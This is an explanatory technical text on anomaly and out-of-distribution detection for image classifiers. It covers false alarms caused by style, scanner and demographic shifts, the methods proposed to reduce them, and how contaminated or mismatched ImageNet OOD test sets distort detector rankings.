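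They recommend methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' theorem, this requires some description of that other distribution, which the user lacks. They acknowledge that a representative class of "anything else" is often unrealistic, for example in autonomous driving, where each surprise is different. Every detector must make assumptions about the anomalies, so a proof that classifier-based detection cannot work for all of them does not distinguish it from the alternatives.

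An imperfect detector can still be worth running. In the table above, the large model catches 44% of ImageNet-OOD images while flagging 5% of normal ones. If one input in ten belongs to an unknown class, 1,000 inputs produce 44 real alarms and 45 false ones. Without the detector, the classifier would have given all 100 unknown objects a familiar label. But if only one input in 1,000 is unknown, fewer than 1% of the alarms are real.

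## Normal inputs flagged because of their style or group

The repairs tested on Waterbirds mostly try to stop a familiar background from hiding an unknown object. Irrelevant features can also cause the opposite error, a false alarm. A healthy patient's scan may look unusual because it came from a different scanner, and a sound part may look unusual because the factory changed its lamps. (In the resizing experiment on factory images, a change of style made detectors miss defects because it lowered the scores instead of raising them.)

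### Why a rare style gets a high score

A one-class detector trains only on normal data, so it can treat any regularity in that data as part of being normal. Suppose a hospital trains a detector on healthy scans, 95% from an old machine and 5% from a new one that produces darker images. Brightness averages 0 on the old machine and −4 on the new one, with a standard deviation of 1 on each, so the whole training set has a mean of −0.2 and a variance of 1.76. If the anomaly score is the squared distance from the mean divided by the variance, a typical healthy scan from the new machine scores $3.8^2/1.76 \approx 8.2$, and one from the old machine scores about 0.02. If the training set had equal numbers of scans from the two machines, both would score 0.8.

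*Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes the problem as telling anomalies apart from normal inputs that have a new style, without any anomalies to learn from.

A narrow model of normality can make the problem worse. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) compared two detectors on photographs of faces. One fitted a single sphere around the normal data, and the other was an autoencoder, which can represent several kinds of normal face. The single-sphere detector's results were less equal across demographic groups.

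### Shifted photographs, digits and drawings

Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023) built an early benchmark in *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*. They trained detectors on normal images in one style and tested them on normal and anomalous images in other styles. For MVTec AD and CIFAR-10, they made the other styles by changing the brightness or contrast, blurring the images or adding noise. For handwritten digits, they trained on MNIST and tested on MNIST-M, which puts random coloured patches behind the digits. For PACS, they trained only on photographs, though the dataset also contains paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Except in MVTec AD, they usually treated one class as normal and the others as anomalies.

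Reverse distillation was generally the strongest existing detector. A fixed, pretrained "teacher" network computes an image's features, a narrow layer compresses them, and a "student" network reconstructs them. Training uses only normal images, and the anomaly score measures the mismatch between the original and reconstructed features. The table compares the AUROC (in percent) of reverse distillation and generalized normality learning (GNL), the fix that Cao and colleagues propose.

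| Test images | Reverse distillation | GNL |
|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD, original | 98.6 | 98.0 |
| MVTec AD, changed contrast | 94.1 | 97.5 |
| MVTec AD, added noise | 90.1 | 94.1 |
| MNIST | 98.9 | 96.9 |
| MNIST-M | 58.1 | 70.9 |
| PACS photographs | 81.5 | 87.7 |
| PACS cartoons | 60.3 | 68.0 |
| PACS sketches | 55.1 | 62.4 |

These figures do not measure false alarms directly, because each AUROC compares normal images with anomalies in the same style. As with the resized planks, a change of style can move scores across the old threshold without changing their ranking. Reverse distillation kept an AUROC of 98.9% on blurred MVTec images, but it could still have raised many false alarms on them. A change of style can also worsen the ranking, as it did on MNIST-M. The coloured patches there differ from image to image, so they probably add variation to the scores that hides the difference between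 digits.

During training, GNL penalises differences between the features of a normal image and those of altered copies. Cao and colleagues did not use shearing or shifting to make the copies, since these could turn a normal image into an anomaly. During testing, GNL blends the features of the test image with those of a random training image, matching values by rank. If a feature has the values 1, 3 and 5 in the test image and 10, 20 and 30 in the training image, an equal blend gives 5.5, 11.5 and 17.5. The blend keeps the pattern within the test image but moves the overall level of its values towards that of the training data.

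On MVTec images with the two strongest contrast changes, GNL's AUROC was still about 90%, while its competitors' scores fell by 30 to 35 points. GNL's scores on sketches and MNIST-M are much better than before but still too low for most uses.

### Dropping the features that vary most between environments

Stylist, from Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking*, uses environment labels, such as "photograph" or "painting", to find out which features carry style. It takes the features of a pretrained network and scores feature $i$ by how much its distribution differs between training environments $a$ and $b$, averaged over all pairs:

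$$\text{score}_i = \mathbb{E}_{a \ne b}\big[\,W\big(f_i(a),\, f_i(b)\big)\big].$$

The Wasserstein distance $W$ is the average distance that values have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two sets with the same number of values, we can compute it by sorting both and averaging the distances between values in the same position. Stylist then drops the features with the highest scores and runs an ordinary detector on the rest.

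Take three features and six normal training images.

| Training image | Shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Photograph 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Painting 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Painting 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Clip art 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Clip art 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |

For texture, the distance between photographs and paintings is $(4 + 5)/2 = 4.5$. Photographs and clip art are 1.5 apart, and paintings and clip art are 3 apart, so the average distance is 3. The averages for colour and shape are 2 and 0.67, so texture is removed first.

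Now suppose the detector receives two sketches, a style absent from training. The sketch of a familiar object has the values $(2, 9, 3)$ and the sketch of an unknown object has $(7, 7, 4)$. With all three features, the familiar object is 4.1 from its nearest training image and the unknown object is 3.3 from its own, so the detector wrongly ranks the familiar object as more anomalous. Without texture, the distances are 1.0 and 3.2, and the ranking is correct.

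Smeu and colleagues tested Stylist on three datasets, using test images in styles absent from training. fMoW contains satellite pictures of buildings, where the style is the continent. DomainNet contains common objects in styles such as photographs, paintings and sketches. COCOShift pastes objects onto landscapes, and in the version reported in the table, the normal classes had a 95% correlation with certain landscapes during training. The table gives AUROC in percent, first with all features of a ResNet-18 and then with the best selection of those features.

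| Detector | fMoW | DomainNet | COCOShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | 46.9 → 54.3 | 50.4 → 51.4 | 52.6 → 58.4 |
| LOF | 58.0 → 60.8 | 51.1 → 52.0 | 83.4 → 86.5 |
| kNN | 59.0 → 60.3 | 50.6 → 50.8 | 79.8 → 85.1 |
| kNN, feature vectors scaled to equal length | 41.9 → 49.9 | 52.5 → 52.8 | 86.2 → 86.2 |

The largest gain, 8 points, only raises a detector from below chance to chance. On DomainNet, every detector performs close to chance with or without Stylist. The gains on COCOShift are more useful, but a better network helps more. With features from BLIP-2, a large vision-language model, kNN reached 96.7% on COCOShift without Stylist and 96.8% with it.

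The best share of features to keep ranged from 5% to 100%. Smeu and colleagues report that with ResNet-18, choosing this share on validation images in the training styles instead of on the test set changed the AUROC by less than 1.5 points. Several of the gains are smaller than 1.5 points, and both ways of choosing the share require examples of novel classes.

Stylist's ranking seems to work. Smeu and colleagues tested it on a set of features, half describing only the object and half only the background, and the top 40% of the ranking were all background features. But Stylist relies on style differing more between environments than content does. If one environment contained mostly cats and another mostly trucks, the features that distinguish cats from trucks would rank high and Stylist would drop them. Class proportions differed little between environments in the three datasets, and equalising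 them improved AUROC by at most 0.9 points.

### Making anomalies that keep the training style

Many datasets have no environment labels. *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts* (Mirzaei, Nafez et al., 2025) instead generates examples of both kinds of change from the normal images.

1. To find the core of an image, they use Grad-CAM, which maps the regions that most influence a pretrained network's output. They multiply the maps of the image and of a lightly altered copy, so that only regions important in both remain.
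2. They find the patch, covering 20% to 50% of the image, with the highest total on this map. They then distort it strongly, for example by warping it. The result is a pseudo-anomaly with an unfamiliar core and the original surroundings.
3. They apply light changes, such as different colours, to normal images and pseudo-anomalies alike without changing their labels.

A fixed pretrained teacher with one trainable layer learns to separate the normal images from the pseudo-anomalies. A student network learns to agree with the teacher on normal images and disagree on pseudo-anomalies. Let $x$ and $x^+$ be two lightly altered copies of a normal image, $x^-$ the distorted version of $x$, and $c(a,b)$ the cosine similarity between the student's output for $a$ and the teacher's for $b$. The main part of the student's loss is

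$$-\log \frac{e^{c(x,x)/\gamma} + e^{c(x,x^+)/\gamma}}{\sum_z \big(e^{c(x,z)/\gamma} + e^{c(x^-,z)/\gamma}\big)},$$

where $z$ runs over all images in the training batch and $\gamma$ is a temperature. Raising the numerator makes the student match the teacher on a normal image even when its style changes. Lowering the denominator pushes the student's output for the distorted image away from the teacher's outputs. The anomaly score is the disagreement between the two networks.

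Mirzaei and colleagues tested the method on 12 pairs of datasets. The table shows AUROC (%) before and after the style change, including results for UniAD, the competitor with the best average after the change.

| Change of style | Reverse distillation | UniAD | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real streets to a video game | 71.6 → 65.7 | 92.0 → 59.7 | 92.9 → 84.2 |
| Tissue samples from other hospitals | 60.0 → 56.3 | 62.1 → 56.7 | 75.0 → 72.4 |
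| Brain scans with and without the skull | 98.6 → 43.7 | 86.7 → 74.2 | 98.2 → 79.0 |
| MVTec AD, new backgrounds | 98.5 → 56.8 | 86.6 → 72.8 | 94.2 → 87.6 |
| Waterbirds, land to water | 55.9 → 53.6 | 77.1 → 75.0 | 76.5 → 74.0 |
| Average of 12 pairs | 78.3 → 57.6 | 77.1 → 63.9 | 88.3 → 76.6 |

After the change, the new method had the highest AUROC on nine of the 12 pairs. In the brain scans, where tumours were the anomalies, the training images showed the skull and the shifted images did not. Reverse distillation then ranked brains with tumours as slightly more normal than healthy brains. On MVTec AD, reverse distillation did far worse than in the benchmark by Cao and colleagues, because Mirzaei and colleagues replaced the backgrounds instead of adjusting contrast or brightness.

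The pseudo-anomalies account for most of the improvement. Without them, and with a standard teacher-student loss, the AUROC on shifted MVTec images fell from 87.6% to 54.3%. Distorting random patches instead of the core gave 78.0%. According to a theorem in the paper, the error on real anomalies depends partly on how closely the pseudo-anomalies resemble them, and a warped patch looks more like a broken hazelnut than a missing part.

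Mirzaei and colleagues write in the main text that their main experiments used no normal training images in the shifted style, but in an appendix they write that they added 5%. The added images, if used, probably do not explain their method's lead. When they gave several methods the same 20% of shifted images on MVTec AD, their method scored 91.2% after the change in style and GNL scored 65.7%.

### Chest X-rays by sex, age and race

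Demographic groups, like styles, can be rare in training data. Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, trained detectors on healthy chest X-rays from three large American collections. They varied a group's share of the training set from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of images constant. The main detector was an autoencoder that rebuilds a pretrained network's features. As a group's share shrank, the group's anomaly scores rose, and the detector flagged more of its healthy members.

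An AUROC computed separately for each group can miss this. Suppose a healthy man scores 1 and a diseased man 3, while a healthy woman scores 4 and a diseased woman 6. The AUROC is 100% within each group, but any threshold that catches both diseased patients also flags the healthy woman. Meissen and colleagues therefore propose the subgroup AUROC (sAUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient from the whole population scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy member of the group. In this example, the sAUROC is 100% for men and 50% for women.

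A group's sAUROC rose almost linearly with its share of the training data. Changing the training data from no women to only women raised sAUROC for women by about 9 points, and the equivalent change for men raised theirs by 5. The gain was about 7 points for patients aged up to 31 and 4 for those over 60. The correlation between share and sAUROC was 0.98 for sex and 0.97 for age, but only 0.68 for race. For race, the researchers could compare only Black and white patients in one collection. A straight line between the results at 0% and 100% predicted the intermediate results with an average error of about 0.6 points.

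Training on equal numbers of men and women did not make detection equally accurate for both. In one collection, sAUROC was still 71% for men and 60% for women. The gap was smallest when women made up 70%, 80% and 100% of the training data in the three collections, respectively. With equal shares of each racial group, however, there was no significant difference by race. In a training set that reflected one hospital's patients, the gap between men and women was 4.2 points among young patients and 8.5 among old patients.

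Part of the linear trend comes from how sAUROC is calculated. Adding men to the training set also raises the scores of diseased women, which improves the sAUROC of men even if their own scores stay the same. Meissen and colleagues also computed ordinary AUROC for each group in one collection, and it did not improve as the group's share grew. This suggests that changing a group's share mostly shifts its scores up or down, without making its sick members easier to tell from its healthy ones.

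If so, a separate threshold for each group would remove much of the inequality. Meissen and colleagues object that a patient's group is often not recorded. Each added attribute also multiplies the number of thresholds, so two sexes, three age bands and five ethnic groups would need 30, each based on fewer patients.

### Brain scans by age, sex and scanner

A larger study of brain scans found similar differences. Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, trained six detectors on nearly 3,000 healthy people aged 6 to 89 and chose each detector's threshold using separate scans with lesions. On 725 other healthy people, all six flagged more of the brain in older people than in younger ones, and more in men than in women. On the chest X-rays, women fared worse, so the direction of the bias depends on the data. The detectors that were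 best at finding lesions were generally among the least biased.

The share of healthy tissue flagged also varied by scanner and was highest on scans from older 1.5-tesla machines, which were scarce in the training data and produced poorer images. Because the threshold stayed fixed, these results are direct evidence of false alarms, unlike the AUROCs for shifted photographs.

Training on 3% of the original data barely changed how well most of the detectors found lesions, or how much healthy tissue they flagged in one test set from a familiar kind of scanner. This is compatible with the X-ray results, because Meissen and colleagues changed the mix of patients, not the number of images. Collecting more scans from the same sources would therefore do little to help detectors handle people or scanners that those sources rarely include.

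### What a detector gives up by ignoring a feature

Suppose that, in the earlier brightness example, a disease darkens scans by 4 units, as much as the new machine does. The table gives the anomaly score of a typical scan under four policies.

| Scan | Brightness | Trained on old machine only | Trained equally on both | Brightness ignored | Compared with same machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, old machine | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
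| Healthy, new machine | −4 | 16 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Diseased, old machine | −4 | 16 | 0.8 | 0 | 16 |
| Diseased, new machine | −8 | 64 | 7.2 | 0 | 16 |

Brightness alone cannot distinguish a healthy patient on the new machine from a diseased patient on the old one. Training equally on both machines removes the false alarm, but the detector then misses the disease on the old machine. A detector that ignores brightness misses the disease on both machines.

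For a radiologist looking for disease, the darkness of a new machine's images is spurious, but an engineer who monitors the scanners wants an alarm for those darker images and not for disease.

The methods for handling style shifts all ignore some changes, which can hide real anomalies. Stylist would drop brightness if it differed enough between machines. The teacher-student method treats colour changes as harmless, so it would miss a disease whose only sign is a change of colour. GNL's blending would move a diseased scan's brightness from −4 to −2 if the training image averaged 0, cutting its anomaly score from 16 to 4.

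Frotscher and colleagues found signs of such a trade-off in real scans. Detectors that compare a pretrained network's features mostly kept their accuracy on unfamiliar scanners but were poor at finding small lesions. Those that rebuild the image itself found more lesions overall but lost accuracy on unfamiliar scanners, especially when the lesions were large.

Comparing each scan only with others from the same machine avoids the problem in the table, but it requires a record of which machine produced each scan and enough healthy scans from that machine. If nearly everyone scanned on the new machine has the disease, the average brightness of its scans will be close to −8, and the healthy patients will look unusual. Frotscher and colleagues suggest adjusting thresholds for age and sex as well as for the scanner. A detector that compares each brain with others in the same age group would raise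 fewer false alarms over normal ageing, but it could also classify a disease that is common at that age as normal.

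## ImageNet: what the standard test sets measure

The usual large-scale test for post-hoc detectors takes its normal images from ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.2 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. The OOD images come from other collections. If an OOD image contains one of the 1,000 kinds of object, a detector can lose points for recognising it. A detector can also gain points just by noticing that the OOD images are a different kind of photograph.

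### How OpenOOD assembles its test

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the best known ImageNet test. It takes a network trained on ImageNet-1k, treats 45,000 validation images as normal, and compares their scores with those of images from five OOD sets. The "near" group is NINCO and SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1k. The "far" group is iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. Because the 1,000 classes are so varied, there is no obvious way to sort anomalies by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues called a set near if detectors did badly on it and far if they did well.

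With a ResNet-50, MSP had an AUROC of 76.0% on the near group and 85.2% on the far group. ASH removes most of a network's activations before computing a score from the logits. It reached 78.2% and 95.7%, about 2 points higher than MSP on the near group and 10 points higher on the far group. On CIFAR-10, ASH did much worse than MSP. No detector was best on every benchmark.

Earlier researchers often tuned their detectors on the test anomalies. OpenOOD reserves 1,763 images from OpenImage-O for tuning and keeps their categories out of the test. These images still come from the same source as one of the test sets, so tuning can adapt a detector to that source.

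### Normal objects among the anomalies

All these tests assume that no OOD image contains an object from the 1,000 normal classes, even in the background. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked this in *In or Out?* by inspecting 400 random images from each of the common test sets. They found two kinds of contamination. Some categories overlap with an ImageNet class by definition, as "hayfield" in Places does with "hay". Some images also contain a normal object by accident, such as a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures.

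One photograph shows a flying fox with oranges in the background. Orange is an ImageNet class, but flying fox is not. A vision transformer recognised the oranges and accepted the image, which counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 misclassified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that the detector flagged the image, which counted as a success.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 supposed anomalies, and 200 of them contain an ImageNet object. A perfect detector flags the other 800. It scores the 200 like any other normal images, so it accepts 190 of them at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images. Its measured FPR95 is 19%, although it has not missed a single anomaly. If $c$ is the contamination rate and $f$ the detector's true rate of missed anomalies, the measured value is

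$$\text{FPR95} = 0.95\,c + (1 - c)\,f.$$

A worse detector can score better than this. If it misses 80 of the 800 real anomalies and recognises the ImageNet object in only half of the other 200 images, it accepts $80 + 100 = 180$ of the 1,000 images and gets an FPR95 of 18%.

The effect is larger if anomalies count as the positives, as in OpenOOD. The detector then has to flag 950 of the 1,000 images, including 150 of the 200 that contain normal objects. To do that, even a perfect detector has to flag 75% of all normal images, so its FPR95 is 75%.

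The table gives the contamination rates that Bitterwolf and colleagues found and the FPR95 that the formula gives for a perfect detector. The last two columns come from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 detectors on a strong vision transformer, EVA02-L. These columns show the lowest FPR95 among those detectors, first on each full set and then on the part of the inspected sample that contained no ImageNet objects. All figures are percentages.

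| OOD set | Images with ImageNet objects | Perfect detector | Best real detector, full set | Best real detector, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 | 56.5 | 25.3 | 9.2 |
| Species | 57.0 | 54.2 | 40.2 | 15.1 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4 | 50.7 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 39.5 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| C-OOD | 38.2 | 36.3 | 13.8 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1 | 30.5 | 48.2 | 35.7 |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9 | 25.6 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
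| Textures | 25.6 | 24.3 | 21.2 | 9.7 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 | 19.2 | 18.0 | 12.3 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Cleaning lowered the measured error on every set, from 22.6% to 12.2% on average. Bitterwolf and colleagues had found the same with an earlier transformer, with a larger drop for the better detector. On Species, cleaning cut FPR95 by 25.6 percentage points for MSP and by 33.2 for the Mahalanobis distance.

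On nine of the 11 full sets, the real detector appears to beat the perfect one, which it can only do by flagging many pictures of ImageNet objects. On Places, for example, it accepted 25.3% of all images, so it must have flagged more than half of those containing a normal object. Flagging these pictures may be reasonable, since many of the objects are small or partly hidden, but a detector that got better at recognising them would rank lower.

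### NINCO and the plain black image

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to avoid this. It has 5,879 photographs in 64 classes, and they inspected every photograph themselves. They checked doubtful cases against dictionaries and biological references, and left out any image that remained unclear.

They also recommend reporting results for each class, because an average hides failures on particular classes. The best combination, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it usually confused with sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. The fur seals can be recognised, since a transformer trained to name the classes of ImageNet-21K, which include fur seals, labelled 92% of these pictures correctly.

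Alongside the photographs, Bitterwolf and colleagues provide 17 sets of simple synthetic images that any detector should flag. The Mahalanobis distance on a pretrained ConvNeXt network did well on NINCO but flagged none of the plain black, white or grey images. It would therefore give no warning if a camera failed or something covered its lens.

### Telling sources apart instead of classes

Removing the normal objects does not make the test's normal and anomalous images comparable. More than half of NINCO's classes come from iNaturalist, a site for wildlife observations, whose photographs may differ from ImageNet's in framing, distance and equipment. A detector could use these differences to separate the two sets of images without detecting that the species are new.

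Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, therefore took their anomalies from ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected in the same way as the normal ones. They removed the 1,000 normal classes and every broader or narrower category, since a category like "frozen dessert" includes the normal class "ice cream". They also removed all living things, because the hierarchy of categories is unreliable for them. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the normal ones, and another six removing mislabelled images. The final dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

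They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. Max-Logit scores an image by its largest logit, and Max-Cosine by the largest cosine similarity between its features and a class's weights. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features lie outside the main directions of the training data. ASH-B is a version of ASH. The table gives average AUROC in percent. The normal images are from ImageNet in the first two columns and from ImageNet-R in the last. ImageNet-R shows ImageNet's classes as paintings, toys, tattoos and so on.

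| Detector | OpenImage-O as anomalies | ImageNet-OOD as anomalies | ImageNet-R as normal, ImageNet-OOD as anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| Max-Logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 36.3 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points and ViM beats it by 4.3. Neither beats MSP on ImageNet-OOD, where the largest gain is 0.9 points, for Max-Cosine. (The paper gives the best gain as 0.7, which is Max-Logit's.) Contamination cannot explain much of the difference, because under 5% of OpenImage-O is contaminated. However, the two sets depict different subjects, and ImageNet-OOD has no animals or plants, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the images' source.

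The last column is more direct evidence. All the detectors score below 50%, so they usually rate a painting of a known object as more anomalous than a photograph of an unknown one. Every detector in the table does worse than MSP in this column, and most do much worse.

Yang and colleagues also zoomed in on an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich. The classifier's confidence in "ostrich" fell only from nearly 100% to 98%. MSP still rated the zoomed picture as more normal than 95% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but with ViM that share fell from over 99% to 62%. This is a single image, but the researchers also compared the detectors' rankings and found more broadly that ViM tends to flag pictures that look like textures and ASH-B tends to flag pictures that look like text. OpenImage-O appears to contain more of both kinds of picture.

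In another check, they ran the detectors on five networks with random weights. An untrained network hasn't learned what normal images look like, so AUROC should be about 50%, as it was on ImageNet-OOD. But the detectors gave blurred ImageNet photographs higher anomaly scores than the originals, and noisy ones lower scores. Differences in image quality can therefore affect the scores even before training.

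Max-Logit's small gain over MSP on ImageNet-OOD comes from accepting more normal images that the classifier gets wrong. Max-Logit separated misclassified normal images from the anomalies better than MSP did, with an AUROC of 61.8% against 54.7%, but did slightly worse on correctly classified ones, at 86.3% against 86.9%. This behavior suits a user who is looking for new classes, but not one who wants to catch the classifier's mistakes.

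### Degrees of shift instead of a yes or no

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object to labelling every image as either an anomaly or not. They compare the problem to the sorites paradox, in which no single grain marks the point where a shrinking heap of sand stops being a heap. For example, "African bush elephant" is hardly a new class for a network that knows "African elephant". They instead measure how far each image is from ImageNet-1k in content and in style.

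To do this, they rotate each image's CLIP vector with an orthogonal matrix, so that the first half represents content and the second half represents style. They trained the matrix on captions, because captions are easy to edit. If one caption is "a sketch of a dog", then "a photo of a dog" should be closer to it in the first half, and "a sketch of a car" should be closer in the second. They then applied the matrix to images. The semantic shift of an image $x$ is the distance between the content halves of $x$ and its nearest neighbour in ImageNet-1k,

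$$D_{\text{sem}}(x) = \min_{x'} \mathrm{dist}(x_{\text{sem}}, x'_{\text{sem}}),$$

and the covariate shift is the same distance for the style halves. In practice, they used the tenth nearest neighbour to reduce noise.

They divided each kind of shift into eight levels and sorted more than 11 million ImageNet-21K images into the resulting 64-cell grid. Because ImageNet-21K has little variety in style, they also generated images in 51 styles, from film noir to papercut. The table shows each detector's average gain or loss in AUROC points per level of shift.

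| Detector | ImageNet-21K, content | ImageNet-21K, style | Generated images, content | Generated images, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | +5.59 | −1.95 | +2.33 | +0.23 |
| ODIN | +5.26 | −0.46 | +2.71 | +0.72 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.50 | −1.98 | +2.71 | +2.91 |
| kNN | +6.64 | −2.18 | +3.30 | +1.71 |
| GradNorm | +1.27 | −0.56 | +2.85 | −0.72 |

On ImageNet-21K, most detectors respond mainly to content. MSP gains about 39 points over the seven steps from the lowest level to the highest. A more unusual style makes the anomalies slightly harder to detect. These results seem to contradict Yang and colleagues, who found detectors more sensitive to style than to new classes.

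Results on the generated images may reconcile the two. When styles vary widely, an unusual style makes most detectors more likely to flag an image, and the Mahalanobis distance responds to style as strongly as to content. Long and colleagues suggest that mild changes of style only make content harder to recognise, while drastic ones look anomalous themselves. ImageNet-R has drastic style changes, while ImageNet-21K mostly does not. However, these slopes cannot show whether style or content matters more in general, because a level of style and a level of content are not equal amounts of change.

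The grid also depends on how well CLIP separates content from style. The style half alone is still enough to predict the right class for 7.3% of ImageNet images, compared with 0.1% by chance. In ImageNet-21K, content shift and style shift also tend to occur together. The cell with the least content shift and the most style shift is empty, while the cell with the most of both has 38,703 images.

### 655 anomalies from ImageNet's own validation set

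Fi-ImageNet-1k uses ImageNet's own labelling mistakes instead of images from a separate source. An earlier project, ReImageNet, had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. It marked 474 of these as belonging to no ImageNet class and the other 2,123 as uncertain.

Two trained annotators examined each of these images independently, with five kinds of evidence:

- a description by GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model
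- the results of a reverse image search
- the original ImageNet label
- the ImageNet classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image
- the classes that earlier annotators had often confused with the original label

An image counted as OOD only if no ImageNet object was visible anywhere in it and the annotators could name what it showed. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined, and all three had to reach a consensus.

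They admitted 655 images, which show 522 different things. Another 962 contained an ImageNet object, and 980 remained ambiguous. Of the 474 images that ReImageNet had placed outside ImageNet, they found a valid ImageNet object in 197. More than half of the admitted images show a close relative of the original class, such as a diesel locomotive labelled as an electric one. Others are less closely related to their labels, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool".

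Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 post-hoc detectors on eight networks trained or adapted to classify ImageNet. The lowest FPR95 of the 168 combinations was 64.4%, for DINOv3-7B, a very large network pretrained without labels, with the detector relative Mahalanobis++. This variant of the Mahalanobis distance scales the feature vectors to equal length and compares the distance to each class with the distance to the training data as a whole. ResNet-50's best result was 80.2%. EVA02-L's was 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD.

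These results also qualify the finding that newer detectors hardly improve on MSP. Relative Mahalanobis++ had a lower FPR95 than MSP on all eight networks and a higher AUROC on seven. The AUROC gain was 2.4 points with ResNet-50 and 9.8 with EVA02-L. Yang and colleagues tested only convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1k, and features from broader pretraining contain more information that a distance-based score can use.

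The lowest FPR95 of any kind was about 51%, from a vision-language model, SigLIP2-g, with a method called NegLabel. NegLabel compares an image with the names $t_k$ of the known classes and with a list of negative labels $n_m$, which name things outside them. With $v$ as the image's vector, the anomaly score is

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_m e^{\cos(v,\,n_m)/T}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(v,\,t_k)/T} + \sum_m e^{\cos(v,\,n_m)/T}}.$$

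Suppose a picture of a diesel locomotive has a similarity of 0.14 to "electric locomotive" and 0.16 to "diesel locomotive", and all other similarities are negligible. With $T = 0.01$, the score is $e^{16}/(e^{14} + e^{16}) \approx 0.88$. If "diesel locomotive" is not on the list of negative labels, the score is close to 0. The method therefore depends heavily on which negative labels are chosen. The original method picks words from a general dictionary that are far from every known class, which gave SigLIP2-g an FPR95 of 68.9%. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for 20 easily confused neighbours of each ImageNet class, which lowered it to 51.3%. Using both lists gave 51.2%.

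Using the true names of the 522 anomalies as the negative labels lowered FPR95 to 6.0%. SigLIP2-g can therefore separate most of these images from the normal ones when given the anomalies' names, but a user cannot supply the name of an unforeseen anomaly.

### Images that had already fooled people

Each image in Fi-ImageNet-1k got into ImageNet because people mistakenly confirmed that it showed a particular class. An FPR95 of 64% therefore applies to anomalies that people have already mistaken for something normal, and would greatly overstate how often the same detector misses an ordinary unknown object.

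The selection also has an opposite effect, because the annotators left out anything they could not identify. They saw GPT-5.4's description of each image, so they probably included more images whose contents GPT-5.4 can name. This could favour a list of labels from the same model.

The training data may also be part of the problem. The 655 images are 1.3% of the validation set. If the training set has the same error rate, it contains about 16,000 such images, and some may be diesel locomotives labelled as electric ones. A network trained on those images learns to treat diesel locomotives as normal, and no method of computing an anomaly score from that network can be expected to correct this.

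The difference between Fi-ImageNet-1k and older test sets also depends on the network. EVA02-L's FPR95 is 3.8 times as high on Fi-ImageNet-1k as on NINCO, but ResNet-50's is only 1.4 times as high (80.2% against 59.4%). Pretraining on ImageNet-21K also gives EVA02-L an advantage on ImageNet-OOD, as it did for the models Li and colleagues tested.

### Reading a leaderboard

Anyone reading an ImageNet ranking should first check which OOD sets it uses. OpenOOD's near group averages NINCO with SSB-hard, and about 42% of SSB-hard images contain normal objects. A detector that made no mistakes, and so scored those images like other normal images, would have an AUROC of about 79% on SSB-hard and 90% on the group. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that 20% of ImageNet-O was contaminated, but two years later *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still calls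 it a "valuable benchmark".

The normal set also contains errors, because most benchmarks leave the 655 mislabelled images in it. Under FPR95, a detector can flag 2,500 of the 50,000 validation images, and about a quarter of those flagged by a perfect detector would be real anomalies.

Small differences between the top detectors mean little. With 655 images, the standard error of FPR95 is up to 2 points, and the two best detectors on Fi-ImageNet-1k were at most 2.8 points apart on any network. A larger test set reduces this error but doesn't fix contamination or differences in source.

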